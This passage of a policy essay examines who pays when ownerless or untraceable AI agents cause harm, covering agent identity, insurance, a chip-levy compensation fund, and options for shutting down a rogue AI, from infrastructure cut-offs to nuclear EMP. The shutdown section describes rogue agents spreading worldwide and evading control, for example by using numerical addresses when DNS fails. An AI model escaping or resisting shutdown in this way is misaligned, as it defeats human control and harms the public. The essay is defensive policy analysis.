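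Neither standard requires anyone to name the human behind an agent. A victim might learn that agent 4,172 has a terrible reputation, but that doesn't identify anyone who could pay for the damage. Holding payments works only for jobs that go through the system. Even then, an evaluator could confirm that an agent had found the data its customer wanted without knowing that the agent stole it.

Users would pay for these checks through fees, and developers would pay to build them. An agent could avoid them by moving to a blockchain without such rules. Hu and Rong acknowledge this, but argue that governments would find it easier to deal with a few protocol builders and chip makers than with many anonymous operators.

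Hu and Rong worry more about legitimacy. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but a few engineers may write a rule into software that nobody can easily change. Hu and Rong would therefore require that people can understand, challenge and revise the rules, and that no small group can use them to dominate others. These conditions are sensible, but they conflict with code that nobody can alter. If a developer keeps the power to correct a mistake, a court can also order the developer to use it. That seems acceptable when other people's money and computers are at risk.

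### Giving an agent an owner

Another approach is to give the agent a legal identity and assets of its own. Hu and Rong discuss a proposal by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein for an "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that AI runs and humans own. A victim could sue the company without finding out which person wrote which instruction.

The company would pay, but only as much as it has. If a company with the $114,072 from the Spore.fun wallet caused a $1 million loss, the victim would recover about 11%. Its owners could leave even less to recover by withdrawing profits every week. Lawmakers could require a minimum amount of capital, but the money would have to be somewhere a court can reach. If only the agent's sealed software can release the funds, a judgment against the company may be worthless. Hu and Rong also point out that punishing the owners wouldn't stop an agent they can't control.

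Property law has ways to assign new owners to abandoned things. First possession lets whoever takes an unowned thing keep it, and accession may give it to the owner of whatever it is attached to. Fagan proposes bounties and subsidies to encourage people to capture ownerless AI.

Applying accession to agents could be very unfair. If an agent belonged to whoever owned the computer it was on, the victim of a hijacking might become responsible for what the hijacker's agent did next. Giving people ownership only if they chose to claim the agent would be safer. Taxpayers or an industry fund would presumably pay the bounties. If a bounty were $5,000 and an agent cost $100 to create, someone could profit by releasing agents anonymously and then "capturing" them.

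### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could require anyone who runs a powerful agent to carry insurance. The operator would pay the premium, and the victim could collect even if the operator had no money. An insurer might also insist on precautions or refuse to cover reckless operators.

Insurers would struggle to set the price. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave thin records and don't always behave the same way twice. Suppose the average claim is $250,000. If one agent in 5,000 causes a claim each year, the expected cost per agent is $50. If one in 50 does, the expected cost is $5,000. An insurer that can't tell which figure is closer to the truth will charge a lot or refuse to sell. It also has to worry that thousands of agents using the same model will fail in the same way on the same day.

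A cloud company could ask for proof of insurance before renting out a machine, but an operator could avoid this by using a home computer, an open market or a hijacked server. Insurance therefore doesn't help when nobody knows who the operator is, and victims would still need someone else to pay.

### A compensation fund

Motor insurance has the same problem, because some drivers don't buy it and others drive away after a crash. Every EU country must have a body that compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau does this with a levy on insurers, so insured drivers end up covering the cost through their premiums.

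EU law lets these bodies refuse claims for property damage by an unidentified vehicle, unless someone was also seriously injured. The rule is meant to limit fraud by people who damage their own cars and blame an unknown driver. An AI fund couldn't copy it, because most of the fund's claims would be for damaged systems and lost data. The fund would need another safeguard, such as an independent examination of claimants' logs, against companies that blamed an unknown agent for their own mistakes.

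The oil industry's system is closer to what AI needs. Under international treaties, a tanker's owner is liable for a spill without proof of fault, up to a limit, and generally must carry insurance. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay if the damage exceeds the limit or the owner can't pay. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. The funds can also pay when nobody identifies the ship, if evidence shows that the oil came from a tanker. They accepted claims on this basis after tar washed up on Israel's coast in 2021.

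This system relies on a small number of large companies that benefit from the oil trade. An AI fund could similarly collect a levy from the few companies that make data-centre chips. Suppose they sell 5 million chips a year at an average of $30,000. If the fund pays 2,000 claims averaging $50,000 and spends another 15% on administration, it needs:

2,000 × $50,000 × 1.15 = $115 million

That is a levy of $23 per chip, or less than 0.1% of the price. All these inputs are guesses, and the number of claims is the least certain. Ten times as many claims would raise the levy to $230 per chip, which is still under 1% of the price.

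Chip makers would probably pass the levy on to cloud companies and their customers. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would then help pay for break-ins by strangers. Sharing the loss this way is easier to defend than leaving all of it with whoever got hacked, but a flat levy gives nobody a reason to be more careful. The fund should be able to recover its money from any operator whom investigators identify later. It could also charge chip makers less for chips that go to cloud companies that vet their customers well.

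Buyers could evade the levy by using smuggled chips or chips from countries outside the scheme. A levy on data-centre chips also wouldn't cover models that run on phones and TV boxes. These gaps would reduce the fund's income, but victims could still claim, since they wouldn't have to show that the chip's owner had paid the levy.

A single large attack could exhaust the fund. If the fund could pay at most $500 million for one incident and a worm caused $2 billion of damage, each victim would recover a quarter of their losses. The oil funds also have limits and reduce payments when claims exceed them.

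Any of these measures would face political doubts. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that 24 US experts surveyed in early 2025 were pessimistic about most legal measures against catastrophic harm from AI, and grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. But the survey came before the break-ins of 2026, which have led to several bills.

### What a shutdown would cost everyone else

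If nobody can find the owner or switch off the agent, a government might cut off the infrastructure the agent runs on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers the most extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Nobody would seriously consider such measures against an agent that costs a manufacturer $50,000 a day.

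The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that about 150 explosions would be needed to cover a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses. The buildings of large data centers might protect the equipment inside, but the pulses could wreck the power grid that everyone else depends on. Other nuclear states might also think they were under attack and strike back.

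Shutting down the internet is less violent but also very hard. One method is to target the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. If all the servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, which most people could not. Another method is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes they announce to other networks, but many of those operators are outside the United States.

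Governments could also disconnect undersea cables and internet exchange points, the buildings where networks exchange traffic. There are more than 600 active or planned cables and more than 1,000 exchange points. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the rest would take other routes. None of these methods would remove the AI from machines it had already reached.

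Shutting down the internet would disrupt hospitals, payment systems and emergency services whether or not it stopped the AI. The world produces more than $300 billion of goods and services a day. If the shutdown stopped only a tenth of that, it would cost over $30 billion a day, not counting any deaths.

Vermeer also considers fighting the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would try to delete it. Both would run on machines whose owners hadn't agreed to host them, so an owner might end up paying for the electricity used by both the rogue AI and the program fighting it.

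Cutting the power to particular data centres would do much less damage. Vermeer leaves local measures out of the main analysis but suggests authorities might prefer them when they know where the AI is. Cutting power to a whole region is a poor substitute because most large data centres have batteries and generators, so homes would lose power first. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month needs about 30 a day. If each missing kilowatt-hour costs it $5 in spoiled food and lost work, a day without power costs $150, or $150 million for a million households. The outage could also kill people who rely on medical equipment at home.

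### Who could order a shutdown

In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, and radio stations in a wider range of emergencies. Congress wrote the act long before the internet, and using it for a general shutdown could be challenged. The energy secretary can issue emergency orders to electricity companies, but mainly to keep the grid working. This power probably does not cover blacking out a region to stop a computer program. A court order or an agreement with the operator would be a safer basis for disconnecting one data centre.

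Other governments have clearer powers. India's rules, for example, let senior officials suspend telecoms services in an area for up to 15 days in a public emergency or for public safety. But no government has general authority to shut down networks in another country.

A state that did so anyway could plead necessity under the International Law Commission's 2001 rules. It would have to show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that the action did not seriously damage another state's essential interests. The second condition would be very hard to meet for a global shutdown. Even if the plea succeeded, the state might still have to pay for the losses it caused.

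The government would also need to know what it was fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to attribute the attack before they could shape an international response. If they blamed the wrong country, they might cut off uninvolved people and start a conflict.

People who lost power or internet access might get no compensation. The Communications Act provides for compensation to the owners of facilities the president takes over or closes, but not to their customers. Courts have also allowed governments to destroy property in an emergency without paying. In 1941 the US Army blew up oil depots in Manila to keep them from the Japanese, and the Supreme Court later held that the oil companies that owned them had no right to compensation for the depots.

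A law that authorises a shutdown should therefore also specify who compensates the people the shutdown cuts off. The chip levy would cover little of that compensation. One day without power for a million households would cost $150 million, more than the fund in the example would collect in a year.
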